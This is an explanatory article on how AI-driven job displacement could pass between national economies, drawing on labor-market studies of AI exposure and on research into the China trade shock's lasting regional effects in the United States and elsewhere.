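# How AI-driven job losses would spread between national economies

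## What does it mean for AI job losses to spread between countries?

When a company replaces workers with artificial intelligence (AI), those workers may live in another country. Job losses can spread between countries through trade, outsourcing contracts, payments to foreign AI suppliers, migration and finance. This matters most to countries that earn much of their income by working for foreign firms.

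Suppose a US retailer pays a contractor in Manila $4 million a year to answer customers' calls and emails, a common arrangement. The retailer cancels the contract and instead pays a US software company $1 million a year for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and issues the refund. The $3 million the retailer saves each year goes to its shareholders, or to its customers if competition pushes prices down. The software company spends some of its $1 million on electricity and chips. The contractor in Manila loses $4 million a year that had gone to wages, rent and profit. Some of the support staff will find other jobs quickly, so the lasting loss is smaller, but nearly all of it falls in the Philippines, while nearly all of the gain stays in the United States. If the staff had worked in Ohio, a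 single government could have taxed the people who gained to support those who lost income.

Displacement is the loss of jobs or paid hours because a machine or AI system now does the tasks. The retailer's decision to move its support work to workers abroad was offshoring. Bringing such tasks back is reshoring, though in this case the tasks leave Manila and hardly any American gets a job. Customer support is one of the tradables, the goods and services that firms can sell across borders. The Manila staff spent much of their pay on local services such as meals, haircuts and bus rides, which sellers provide mainly to people nearby, so the cooks and drivers lose income too.

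A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. If many foreign clients can switch to AI agents, Manila contractors will have to cut their fees to keep their clients. The Philippines' terms of trade will then worsen, and the country will have to sell more hours of support to pay for each barrel of imported oil. Workers who keep their jobs can also lose in this way.

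The most quoted numbers in this field measure exposure, the share of a job's, region's or country's work that a shock could affect. Researchers usually calculate exposure by splitting each occupation into tasks, rating how far a language model could take over each task, and adding up the ratings. *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) cites research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which Georgieva heads, that found about 40 percent of jobs exposed worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies. The IMF's earlier analysis, *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies* (2025), found a similar split in Asia, with about half of jobs exposed in the advanced economies and about a quarter in the emerging ones. These percentages are not forecasts of job losses, because AI may instead make workers in exposed jobs faster or better, which economists call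 augmentation. The IMF found more jobs of that kind in Asia's advanced economies than in its emerging ones. A poorer country can therefore have fewer exposed jobs but also a smaller share of them that AI would augment.

### The task view of automation

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A support worker in Manila reads messages, searches records, decides on refunds and calms angry customers, and an AI agent may take over some of these tasks but not others. The effect on the number of jobs depends on three forces.

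AI displaces workers when it takes over tasks that people used to do. It also lowers costs, which can offset this by raising demand. If AI halves the human time that each support case needs, and cheaper support leads firms to offer twice as much of it, total human hours do not change. Whether demand grows by that much varies a great deal between products. AI also creates new tasks, such as writing prompts, checking the output of AI systems and building agents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) recounts that new tasks largely made up for the old ones in the past, but it also cites work suggesting that over the past four decades displacement has sped up and new work has not always kept pace.

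Within one country, the three forces at least act on the same labor market, but across borders they can act on different ones. When AI takes over customer support tasks in Manila, the cheaper support raises demand for a retailer in the United States, and the new work of building and supervising AI agents may go to engineers in San Francisco or Bangalore. Even if job gains and losses balanced worldwide, the Philippines would still be short of jobs.

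Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that displaced workers are also customers. In their model, a firm that hands a task to AI saves the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI, *c*. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job or public support, and spends a fraction λ of income on the industry's output. Industry sales therefore fall by λ(1 − η)*w* for each automated task. With *N* equal competitors, the firm that automates bears only 1/*N* of that fall but keeps the whole saving, so every firm automates more than is best for the firms as a group. For illustration, they assume that AI costs 30 percent of the wage and that workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30 percent of lost income. With very many competitors, firms then automate at twice the rate that would maximize their joint profit.

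This result is theoretical. The basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing in the industry, but the result holds when the two economists relax both assumptions. The model also has only one industry and no borders. If the displaced workers are in Manila, λ falls close to zero because Filipino support staff buy almost nothing from the American retailer. The retailer and its rivals then have no shared reason to limit automation, and shops in Manila lose the sales instead.

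### Common shocks and transmitted shocks

AI can eliminate jobs in a country through a common shock or a transmitted shock. A common shock reaches all countries at once, and each gains or loses according to its mix of jobs and how fast its firms adopt the technology. A transmitted shock starts in one country and reaches another through some link between them, so it can hurt a country where nobody uses AI. If an American company cancels its support contract with a Manila call center and uses an AI agent instead, the job losses in Manila come from a transmitted shock. If a Manila bank replaces its own call center with the same AI agent, the losses come from a common shock, and they would have happened even if no Philippine firm had ever had an American client.

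AI has features of both. LIRNEasia (2026), an Asian policy research group, points out that earlier industrial technologies spread gradually from a few places, whereas generative AI tools became available worldwide as soon as they were released. Yu and Huang rely on this in *The Uneven Impacts of Generative AI on Labor Demand Across Countries*, which treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a single event that hit 84 countries together. Using 555 million job postings from 2021 to mid-2025, they compare occupations that AI can more easily replace with other occupations, before and after the release. In high-income countries, postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by 5.8 percent relative to the others.

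This kind of comparison cannot separate the effects of AI adoption at home from those of adoption abroad. When a Manila employer doesn't advertise a job, the data look the same whether the employer or its American client bought an AI agent. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much each country, or ideally each firm, depends on foreign customers and what AI those customers have adopted.

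Low average exposure to AI also protects a country less than it seems to. According to the IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia, as summarized in webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026), India and other emerging economies may be shielded at first because so many of their people work on farms, but could be hurt later if AI shrinks the manufacturing and service jobs those people would otherwise have moved into.

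### How much displacement had researchers measured by December 2026?

So far, AI appears to have had very little effect on total employment but a noticeable one on hiring. In October 2026 Georgieva wrote that "there is no apparent impact on the job market" so far, and in the same article reported that employer demand in highly exposed Asia-Pacific occupations had declined by about 10 percent. IMF economists used about 40 million online job postings from 19 Asian economies and found that postings in more exposed occupations had fallen by nearly 10 percent relative to less exposed ones since November 2022. The two statements are compatible because the 10 percent is a relative decline, which can partly reflect growth in postings for less exposed occupations. The decline also appears to have stabilized, and firms that adopted AI increased their demand for labor faster than firms that did not.

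The best American evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll processor ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. A separate analysis in October 2026 by the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

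Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent over the period in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimate a shortfall of 19 percent, because employment in the exposed group stands at 89 percent of its starting level and would be at 110 percent had it kept pace. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a help. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, by IMF staff (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar pattern across countries, linking the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and little scope for AI to complement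 workers.

It is much less certain how much of the 19 percent is due to AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and a weak market for graduates would produce the same pattern. In one comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to about 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8, with a margin of error that includes zero. Adjusting for graduates may go too far, since AI could be replacing what people learn in college. But employment in the two groups had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated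 AI's effect.

Danish data allow a closer look, because the country's registers record every wage payment and its surveys ask firms and workers about AI. Two studies there seem at first to conflict. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out any effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The content of the work had changed, however, with new tasks in overseeing AI and fitting it into the business. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, compared each firm's employment with its own earlier path. After two years, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 6 percent further below that path than non-adopters had, and by late 2025 the gap was 11 percent.

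The later end date probably explains part of the difference. Firm size may also explain some of it, since the whole gap in the central bank's data comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Those firms hired fewer people, above all in exposed occupations, rather than laying staff off. They also employ too few people to noticeably affect the national total. Employment has fallen in highly exposed Danish industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that fall to AI adoption.

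In the American payroll data, too, the young workers' shortfall comes from fewer hires, and departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the possibility that AI may likewise be slowing hiring across the US economy without changing unemployment. Layoff counts are therefore a poor measure of AI job losses. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs tally of 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. The tally includes layoffs that AI did not cause, because the stated reason for a layoff is hard to check, and it omits jobs that companies never filled. It would also miss an outsourcing contractor that stops recruiting because its American clients need fewer people.

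### Why economists turn to past trade shocks

None of these studies isolates job losses in one country caused by firms adopting AI in another. The best-measured cases of sudden, uneven job loss with a foreign cause come from trade, especially the China shock. This was the surge in Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on competing producers abroad, and it left some American regions short of jobs for many years.

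The surge in imports from China is unusually useful to study because it was fast and affected places unevenly. Towns that made furniture faced direct competition, while towns that depended on a hospital or university faced almost none, so economists can compare them. The main causes were China's own reforms and its entry into world trade, so the furniture towns' losses did not simply reflect badly run factories. Customs offices recorded the imports by product, and censuses and tax records tracked workers by place, in some cases for decades afterward. There is less evidence on AI, because customs offices do not record a retailer cancelling a support contract, and the data on generative AI cover four years.

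## What did Chinese import competition do to exposed regions, and why did it last?

American regions whose factories competed with Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs for almost two decades. In 2019 a smaller share of their adults had work than in similar regions with little Chinese competition. Most of the losses stayed where they began, in places like Hickory, North Carolina. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) describes how the evidence overturned economists' expectation that workers would move freely between industries and cities. Under that view, a furniture worker who lost a job in Hickory would soon find another elsewhere, and the damage would spread thinly over everyone with similar skills.

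### How do economists measure a region's exposure?

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They then estimate how much Chinese competition reached each zone. Since import records list products and not towns, the three economists use a shift-share measure. It takes the national change in each industry (the shift) and weights it by that industry's part in the zone's employment (the share):

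*E*ᵢ = 100 × Σⱼ (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ᵢ) × Δ*M*ⱼ / (*Y*ⱼ + *M*ⱼ − *X*ⱼ)

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the number of people in zone *i* who worked in industry *j* at the start, and *L*ᵢ is the total number who worked in the zone. Δ*M*ⱼ is the growth in US imports of that industry's products from China. The last bracket is the initial size of the US market for those products, which is US output *Y*ⱼ plus imports *M*ⱼ minus exports *X*ⱼ.

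Ashby and Colton are two invented towns, each with 10,000 workers, 2,500 of them in factories. Suppose Americans buy $60 billion of furniture and $400 billion of processed food a year, and over a decade yearly imports from China grow by $12 billion in furniture and $2 billion in food. China's share then rises by 20 percentage points in the furniture market and by half a point in the food market. In Ashby 2,000 people make furniture and 500 process food, so its exposure is 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In Colton 200 make furniture and 2,300 process food, so its exposure is 0.02 × 20 + 0.23 × 0.5, or about half a point. Between 2000 and 2012 the average American zone's exposure was 0.89 points per decade. Hickory, where 43 percent of working-age adults had a factory job in 2000, was among the most exposed zones.

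Factory employment was falling across the country for other reasons too, so Autor and colleagues compare zones with similar shares of manufacturing, like Ashby and Colton, which have the same number of factory workers. The remaining difference is in what the factories made. Some towns made goods that competed with Chinese imports, such as sofas, while others made goods that mostly did not, such as soup.

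Even this comparison can mislead. During a housing boom Americans buy more sofas, so imports of Chinese sofas and jobs in American sofa factories can rise together, which makes the imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a second variable that moves with US imports from China but should have no other connection to American jobs. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland). If China sells far more furniture in Denmark, Japan and the United States, the cause probably lies in China. The estimates use only the part of each zone's exposure that these other countries' imports predict. The instrument also uses each zone's industry mix from ten years earlier, so that factories' first reactions to Chinese competition cannot distort it. It would still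 fail if demand for furniture changed in all the rich countries at once.

### How many jobs did the imports cost?

*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that Chinese import competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the decline in those years. The loss was modest relative to the whole US labor market, but the jobs were concentrated in places that made textiles, furniture and home electronics.

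*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of the local effect. It compares zones one standard deviation apart in exposure, which is roughly the distance between a typical zone and the average. By 2010 the more exposed zone had lost additional manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its 2000 population aged 18 to 64, and by 2019 the loss had grown to 1.4 percent. Manufacturing employed only 10.6 percent of working-age adults in 2000, so the 2019 loss amounts to about one manufacturing job in seven. In a zone with 200,000 working-age adults, that is about 2,800 of 21,000 factory jobs. More than a third of American manufacturing workers lived in zones at least one standard deviation more exposed than average.

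Journalists often quote a much larger number. Rogelberg (2026), in *'The gains will be substantial'*, a Fortune article about AI and jobs, reports that Chinese production accounted for 59.3 percent of all US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019. Stanford SCCEI's research summary *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* words it the same way. The figure comes from the 2021 paper by Autor and colleagues, where it refers only to the fall in manufacturing jobs as a share of the working-age population, which was 2.68 percentage points over those years. They estimated that each point of exposure per decade lowered this share by 1.79 points, and the average zone had 0.89 points of exposure. Multiplying the two gives 1.59 points, which is 59.3 percent of 2.68. Using census surveys instead of employers' job counts, they got 50.9 percent.

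So the 59.3 percent describes a fall in a ratio, which would have dropped as the population grew even if no factory had closed. It is also higher than "a quarter" for three other reasons. It covers twelve more years, in which the estimated damage from China continued while national manufacturing employment began to recover. It also counts all the growth in Chinese imports as a shock from China. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 study had estimated a loss of about 2 million jobs on that basis, then cut it to 982,000 because part of the import growth came from American demand. Finally, the 2021 paper measured imports relative to the size of the US market, whereas the 2013 study measured them in dollars per worker. The economist Marianne Bertrand, who discussed the 2021 paper, doubted that the shock explained so much of the national decline, but added that this did not weaken the findings on the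 hardest-hit communities (Bertrand 2021). The estimates for 2000 to 2007 are safer to quote for national job losses.

The local estimate is easier to apply to a single town. If Ashby and Colton each had 15,000 working-age adults and started with 2,500 factory jobs, Ashby would have about 940 fewer factory jobs than Colton by 2019.

Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that income per person also grew by 1.76 percentage points less between 2000 and 2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Low-wage workers lost the largest share of their pay. In a review of the research, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) reported that workers who started out in firms competing with China, especially the lowest-paid, changed jobs more often and earned less over their lifetimes. Import competition also led more children to grow up in poor single-parent households, more men to die of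 drug overdoses, and voters to move toward the right.

### Did the exposed places recover?

In their 2016 review, Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote that new jobs in other industries had "yet to materialize". With more years of data, the 2025 team found that those jobs had since appeared, but that most had gone to people other than the displaced workers.

Payroll records that follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019 show who left factory jobs, where they went, and who took the new jobs. Until 2010, growth outside manufacturing made up for only about 60 percent of the factory jobs lost in exposed zones, but then it sped up. By 2019, a zone with one standard deviation more exposure had gained non-manufacturing jobs equal to 3.5 percent of its initial working-age population and lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent, which put it 2.1 percent ahead of the average zone.

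Yet the share of adults in work was 1.4 points lower in the more exposed zone in 2010 and still about 1 point lower in 2019, because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age adults and 6,000 jobs, so 60 percent of adults work. By the team's estimates, one standard deviation more exposure would leave the town with about 210 extra jobs and about 500 extra working-age adults, so about 59 percent of all its working-age adults would work.

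Nearly all the extra workers came from two groups of newcomers. The first was people who were under 18 in 2000 and took their first jobs in exposed zones from about 2010 onward, many of them US-born Hispanics. The second was adults with no recorded job in 2000, largely immigrants. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net gain in jobs, and college graduates for almost all of it.

More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops and restaurants. The new jobs paid less than the ones they replaced. About 80 percent of the lost factory jobs had paid wages in the top two-thirds of the US distribution, while 62 percent of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third. Among workers without a college degree, high-paid jobs disappeared.

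Autor and colleagues report that most existing factory workers stayed in manufacturing until retirement, with slower pay growth, while some left work altogether. Moves from manufacturing into other local industries explain only about 14 percent of the manufacturing decline. The largest part, 56 percent, came from young people who never entered manufacturing, because factories did not replace the workers who retired. People in exposed zones also became less likely to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what textbook models predict. Employment fell sharply among workers who started in the bottom third of earnings, while those in the top third had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

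Firms adjusted better than their workers did. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the shift from factory jobs to service jobs took place within the same companies. A firm might close a plant in a small southern town and hire designers, managers and marketing staff in a richer city, but the plant's workers rarely followed those jobs.

The evidence that exposed places gained people is weaker than the evidence that they lost factory jobs. In 2021, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that exposed zones lost immigrants and residents aged 25 to 39, although the effect on the total working-age population was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The 2025 study instead estimated growth of about 5 percent in the working-age population for each standard deviation of exposure. Part of the conflict is probably explained by the 2021 estimates controlling for more of the zones' initial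 characteristics, including their share of foreign-born residents and their population growth since 1970. When the 2025 study adjusted for earlier population patterns, its estimate fell from 5 to 3 percent.

The lower employment rate appears in both studies. The 2025 study's estimate for 2019 is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the 2021 study's estimate, which uses different data, is clearly negative.

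### Why was the adjustment so slow?

Autor and colleagues conclude that Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010. China supplied 23.4 percent of US manufactured imports that year and 23.6 percent in 2018, and factories that moved from China to Vietnam and its neighbors added little competition. The damage to manufacturing employment lasted at least nine more years, so a continuing rise in competition does not explain why it lasted.

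Education made a large difference. The 2021 paper splits the 722 zones by whether their share of college graduates in 2000 was above or below the national median. In the less educated zones, each point of exposure lowered manufacturing employment by 1.74 percent of the working-age population and total employment by 2.47 percent, so jobs outside manufacturing must have disappeared too. In the more educated zones, total employment relative to population eventually rose and the loss of income per person faded by about 2016, mainly because many people left. The working-age population there fell by about 9 percent for each point of exposure. Education levels varied widely even among the most exposed zones. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent most exposed in the country. In Raleigh, 34 percent of working-age adults had a college degree and 17 percent worked in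 manufacturing, while in Hickory only 16 percent had a degree.

This makes low mobility a large part of the answer, but it does not explain why people in less educated zones stayed. Some could not afford a move, and some would have left behind relatives who helped with money or childcare. The places they knew and would have moved to, such as other furniture towns for furniture workers, may also have been hurt by Chinese imports at the same time. The 2025 paper found that exposed zones attracted fewer workers from other zones, which fits this idea, but its data could not show where those workers would have come from.

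Housing probably also kept people from leaving. House prices fell in exposed zones, so an owner in Hickory who sold could afford less elsewhere, while falling rents gave tenants a reason to stay. Housing was also expensive in the big cities where jobs were growing. Lower house prices may have meant fewer new firms too, because many small businesses start with a loan against the owner's home. Autor and colleagues consider these effects plausible but do not estimate how much each contributed. Autor, Dorn and Hanson suspect that low rents, empty commercial buildings and a growing number of retirees who needed care drew immigrants to these zones after 2010.

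When a furniture factory closes, its suppliers of lumber, screws and glue lose orders, and its workers spend less at local shops. Daron Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price found job losses among firms that sold to industries competing with China. Towns also collected less property tax, which left less money for schools and roads. Falling local demand explains the extra losses in the less educated zones fairly well. It explains the average zone less well, since the 2021 paper found almost no change there in the share of adults with jobs outside manufacturing.

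Hickory had also been a cluster, a place where many firms in one industry share suppliers, skilled workers and know-how. When some of these firms close, the others lose some of the benefits that justified the cost of being there, and more of them close. To test this, Autor and colleagues compared zones that depended on a few industries for employment with zones that had a broad mix. The job losses appeared mainly in the specialized zones, but for most years and outcomes the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to be conclusive.

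Government benefits are unlikely to have caused most of the fall in employment. Public payments per person rose faster in exposed zones, but the increase replaced only a small part of the lost income, and aid for poor households hardly changed. Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, the federal programs for pensions and health insurance, which generally require people to have retired or to have a medical finding that they cannot work. These programs probably made it easier to leave work for good. Labor regulation does not seem to explain much either, since the losses were just as bad in states with lower minimum wages and weaker unions.

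Regions that lost coal mining jobs also recovered slowly, so slow recovery is not peculiar to trade. US coal mining employment fell from about 264,000 in 1979 to 80,000 in 2000. The share of adults in work was still measurably lower in coal regions in 2006, and their population began to shrink noticeably only about 25 years after the decline started. The regions hit hardest by the recession of 2007 to 2009 recovered better. Much of the fall in their employment rate had reversed by 2016, and their populations then grew faster than elsewhere. After a recession, most employers hire again, but a closed coal mine or sofa factory usually stays shut. Autor and colleagues do not attribute the persistence to any one cause, and the evidence is not enough to rank the causes with confidence.

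### How did Brazil and Germany compare?

Brazil's tariff cuts in the 1990s exposed some of its regions to far more foreign competition than others. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared these regions, and Autor and colleagues cite their results as a parallel to the American ones. Employment fell persistently in the more exposed regions, and by even more than in the American zones that faced Chinese competition. Manufacturing in the exposed Brazilian regions kept shrinking long after the tariff cuts took effect.

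Losses that grow over time are hard to explain if workers need only a few years to retrain or move, because the gap between regions should then close. They are consistent with the decline of an industrial cluster, where each closure makes the next more likely. Brazil's housing market, benefits and labor laws differ greatly from those of the United States, so American institutions are unlikely to be the main reason regional losses last.

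Germany also began importing far more from China, mostly labor-intensive goods. But China was buying German machine tools and cars, and German exports to China grew along with the imports. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Jens Suedekum found that job growth in exporting regions counteracted the losses in regions that competed with imports. Switzerland's exports to China also grew strongly, and its losses were limited too. In the United States, manufactured imports from China grew by $292 billion between 2000 and 2012, while manufactured exports to China grew by only $71 billion. The United Kingdom had a similar imbalance and, like the United States, large losses.

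Japan gained jobs in places where imports from China grew most, because many of those imports were parts that Japanese factories used in their own products. In French data, firms cut jobs when China sold goods that competed with theirs, but not when it sold them inputs.

A country's total losses therefore depend on what it sells to and buys from the source of the shock. But even if gains offset losses nationally, individual workers can still lose. A German textile worker does not automatically get a job when a car plant in another region is hiring, and German workers in import-competing industries had slower earnings growth than similar workers elsewhere.

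### How well do the estimates hold up?

Much of the criticism concerns national job losses. *You Autor Know* (2025), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that comparing regions can show only how much worse one did than another, not how many jobs the country lost in total.

Suppose cheap Chinese parts help factories create one job per 100 adults in each of two towns, Ashby and Colton, while competing imports destroy three jobs per 100 adults in Ashby and none in Colton. Ashby loses two jobs per 100 adults overall and Colton gains one, so the average loss across the towns is half a job. An economist who compares the towns will correctly find that Ashby did worse by three jobs, but if she assumes that Colton was unaffected, she will put the average loss at 1.5 jobs.

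Autor, Dorn and Hanson acknowledge this limit, but their national totals still assume that the effects common to all regions were small. Acemoglu and colleagues compared industries instead of regions and estimated a loss of 985,000 manufacturing jobs, but AEI objects that this comparison has the same gap. Economists can fill the gap with a model of the whole economy. Using one such model, Lorenzo Caliendo and colleagues attribute about 15 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to China. *The “China Shock” Demystified*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, relies on this lower figure. The figure depends on assumptions about how easily workers move between jobs and regions, so it is not a measurement either.

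AEI adds that without China, other low-wage countries or machines might have taken the same jobs. The share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019, with no obvious break. But by Cato's count the United States gained more than 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 2010 and 2023, so most of the later decline happened before 2010, when Chinese imports were surging.

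Autor and colleagues doubt that machines explain the losses, because zones with many jobs that machines could take were mostly not the zones that competed with China, and because they see no sudden jump in technology after 2001. Some of the jobs would surely have gone eventually even without Chinese competition, but a slower decline would have let more workers retire before their factory closed.

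Critics also stress the benefits of trade that the early studies left out. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated that each extra percentage point of Chinese import penetration lowered US consumer prices by 1.4 percent, and according to Cato, they put the savings at $411,000 per manufacturing job lost. In 2021, Autor and colleagues estimated each zone's loss of income per person and subtracted the gain that lower prices brought to every zone. The number of zones that lost overall depends heavily on the size of that gain.

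| Assumed national gain, as a share of income | Zones with a net loss (of 722) | Share of the US population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 percent (typical of trade models) | 223 | 32.8 percent |
| 0.44 percent (twice that) | 173 | 15.9 percent |
| 1.25 percent (based on Jaravel and Sager) | 82 | 6.3 percent |

Most Americans therefore probably gained from trade with China, and Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, a summary of the 2021 paper, describes the overall US gain as positive but small. But the table counts whole zones, and even in a zone that gained on average, a worker who lost a factory job at 50 may have lost far more in wages than they gained from cheaper goods.

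Firms that buy Chinese inputs may also have hired more. Zhi Wang and colleagues found that cheaper inputs, such as computers and office equipment, raised total employment even in zones that lost many factory jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues had earlier found little sign of job gains among firms that bought from exposed industries. Bloom and colleagues found that gains in services more than offset the manufacturing losses within exposed zones. The 2025 study is closer to the critics on this point, since it also finds that exposed zones ended up with more jobs. It differs from the more optimistic readings mainly because its data show that the laid-off factory workers did not get those jobs.

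A more technical objection concerns the shift-share method itself. Hickory and a furniture town in another state face the same national surge in furniture imports, and any other shock to the furniture industry would hurt both. A method that counts the two towns as independent evidence will make the results look more certain than they are. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales developed a correction for this. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel showed that the method can work even if a zone's industry mix is related to its other problems, as long as the growth of Chinese imports in each industry is unrelated to other shocks to that industry. In most tests by Autor and colleagues, zones and industries that later faced Chinese competition were not already on a different path. They also report that their main conclusions hold under the corrected methods.

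The size of the effect has held up less well, and most of the re-estimates that AEI collects are smaller than the originals. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel found an effect on manufacturing employment 55 percent smaller than in the 2013 study. Bloom and colleagues improved the industry data and found an effect 23 percent smaller, or 58 percent smaller using only 1997 to 2007, which they consider the cleanest comparison. Adam Jakubik and Victor Stolzenburg counted only the value China itself added to its exports, leaving out American parts inside Chinese goods. Their results imply a job gap between two typical zones about 55 percent smaller than the 2013 study implied.

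Changing the measure of exposure can also raise the estimate. AEI calculates that the effect nearly tripled when Acemoglu and colleagues divided imports by the size of the US market instead of the number of workers, and it complains that they gave little reason for the change. The later studies by Autor and colleagues use this newer measure.

Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei's results differ most from those of the 2013 study. They relaxed several of its assumptions, and two of their three estimates suggest that Chinese competition increased manufacturing employment in exposed zones. But those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss. Most of the other re-estimates still show that exposed zones lost more factory jobs than the rest of the country, though the gap is often only about half as large as the 2013 study found.

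## How closely would an AI shock resemble the China shock?

Within the United States, an AI shock would probably hit better-educated workers than the China shock did, and it would spread much more evenly across the country. In cities where people do office work for American firms, such as Manila and Bengaluru, it could look a good deal more like the China shock.

Economists disagree about the comparison even for the United States. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the two shocks are alike and finds this reassuring. Cheap Chinese parts helped American manufacturers raise their real output by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024, and Slok expects cheap AI to do the same for office work. He also appeals to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that people burned more coal after steam engines became more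 efficient. The number of American radiologists, for example, has grown by about 10 percent in a decade, although AI now does part of the work of reading scans. David Autor also expects AI to displace workers, but in a different pattern, and says it "will not be, in any sense, a repeat" of the China shock.

Slok may well be right about total output. But the new jobs that followed the China shock went mostly to people other than the displaced factory workers, so an AI shock that followed the same pattern would still leave many displaced workers worse off.

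### Who would an AI shock hit in the United States, and where?

The most detailed comparison is *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. It counts workers as highly exposed to the China shock if Chinese imports in their industry grew by at least 15 percentage points relative to the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. Imports grew by 77 points in footwear and 70 in toys and sporting goods. About 5 percent of American workers, or 6 million people, were highly exposed, all of them in manufacturing. Another 82 percent had no measured exposure.

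For AI, the group uses exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether AI, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. Nobody knows how many of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job is at risk, so the group tries several cutoffs. Fewer than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, while 27 percent are in occupations where it could do at least half. The table counts the 27 percent as AI-exposed workers.

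| | China shock | AI shock |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers highly exposed | 5 percent | 27 percent |
| Exposed workers with a high school education or less | about 60 percent | 17 percent |
| Exposed workers with an advanced degree | 6 percent | 18 percent |
| Exposed workers in the top third of earners | about a third | 43 percent |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed areas, relative to the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

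Americans have become better educated since 1990, which explains part of the gap. But the gap remains when the group compares exposed workers with the whole workforce of their own time.

Educated and well-paid workers coped much better with the China shock than other workers. Over 16 years, low-wage workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of their initial earnings relative to similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Well-paid workers tended to leave exposed firms early, whereas low-paid workers often stayed until the mass layoffs. The best-paid workers also recovered fastest after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Better-educated places such as Raleigh also did fine, and Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, adds the example of San Jose in the group's podcast *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026).

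Job losses should also do less harm if they are spread out. About 30 million American jobs disappear every year through layoffs and closures, and most of the workers find new ones. A few million more losses spread across the country would be hard to notice, but Hickory lost more jobs than its local economy could absorb.

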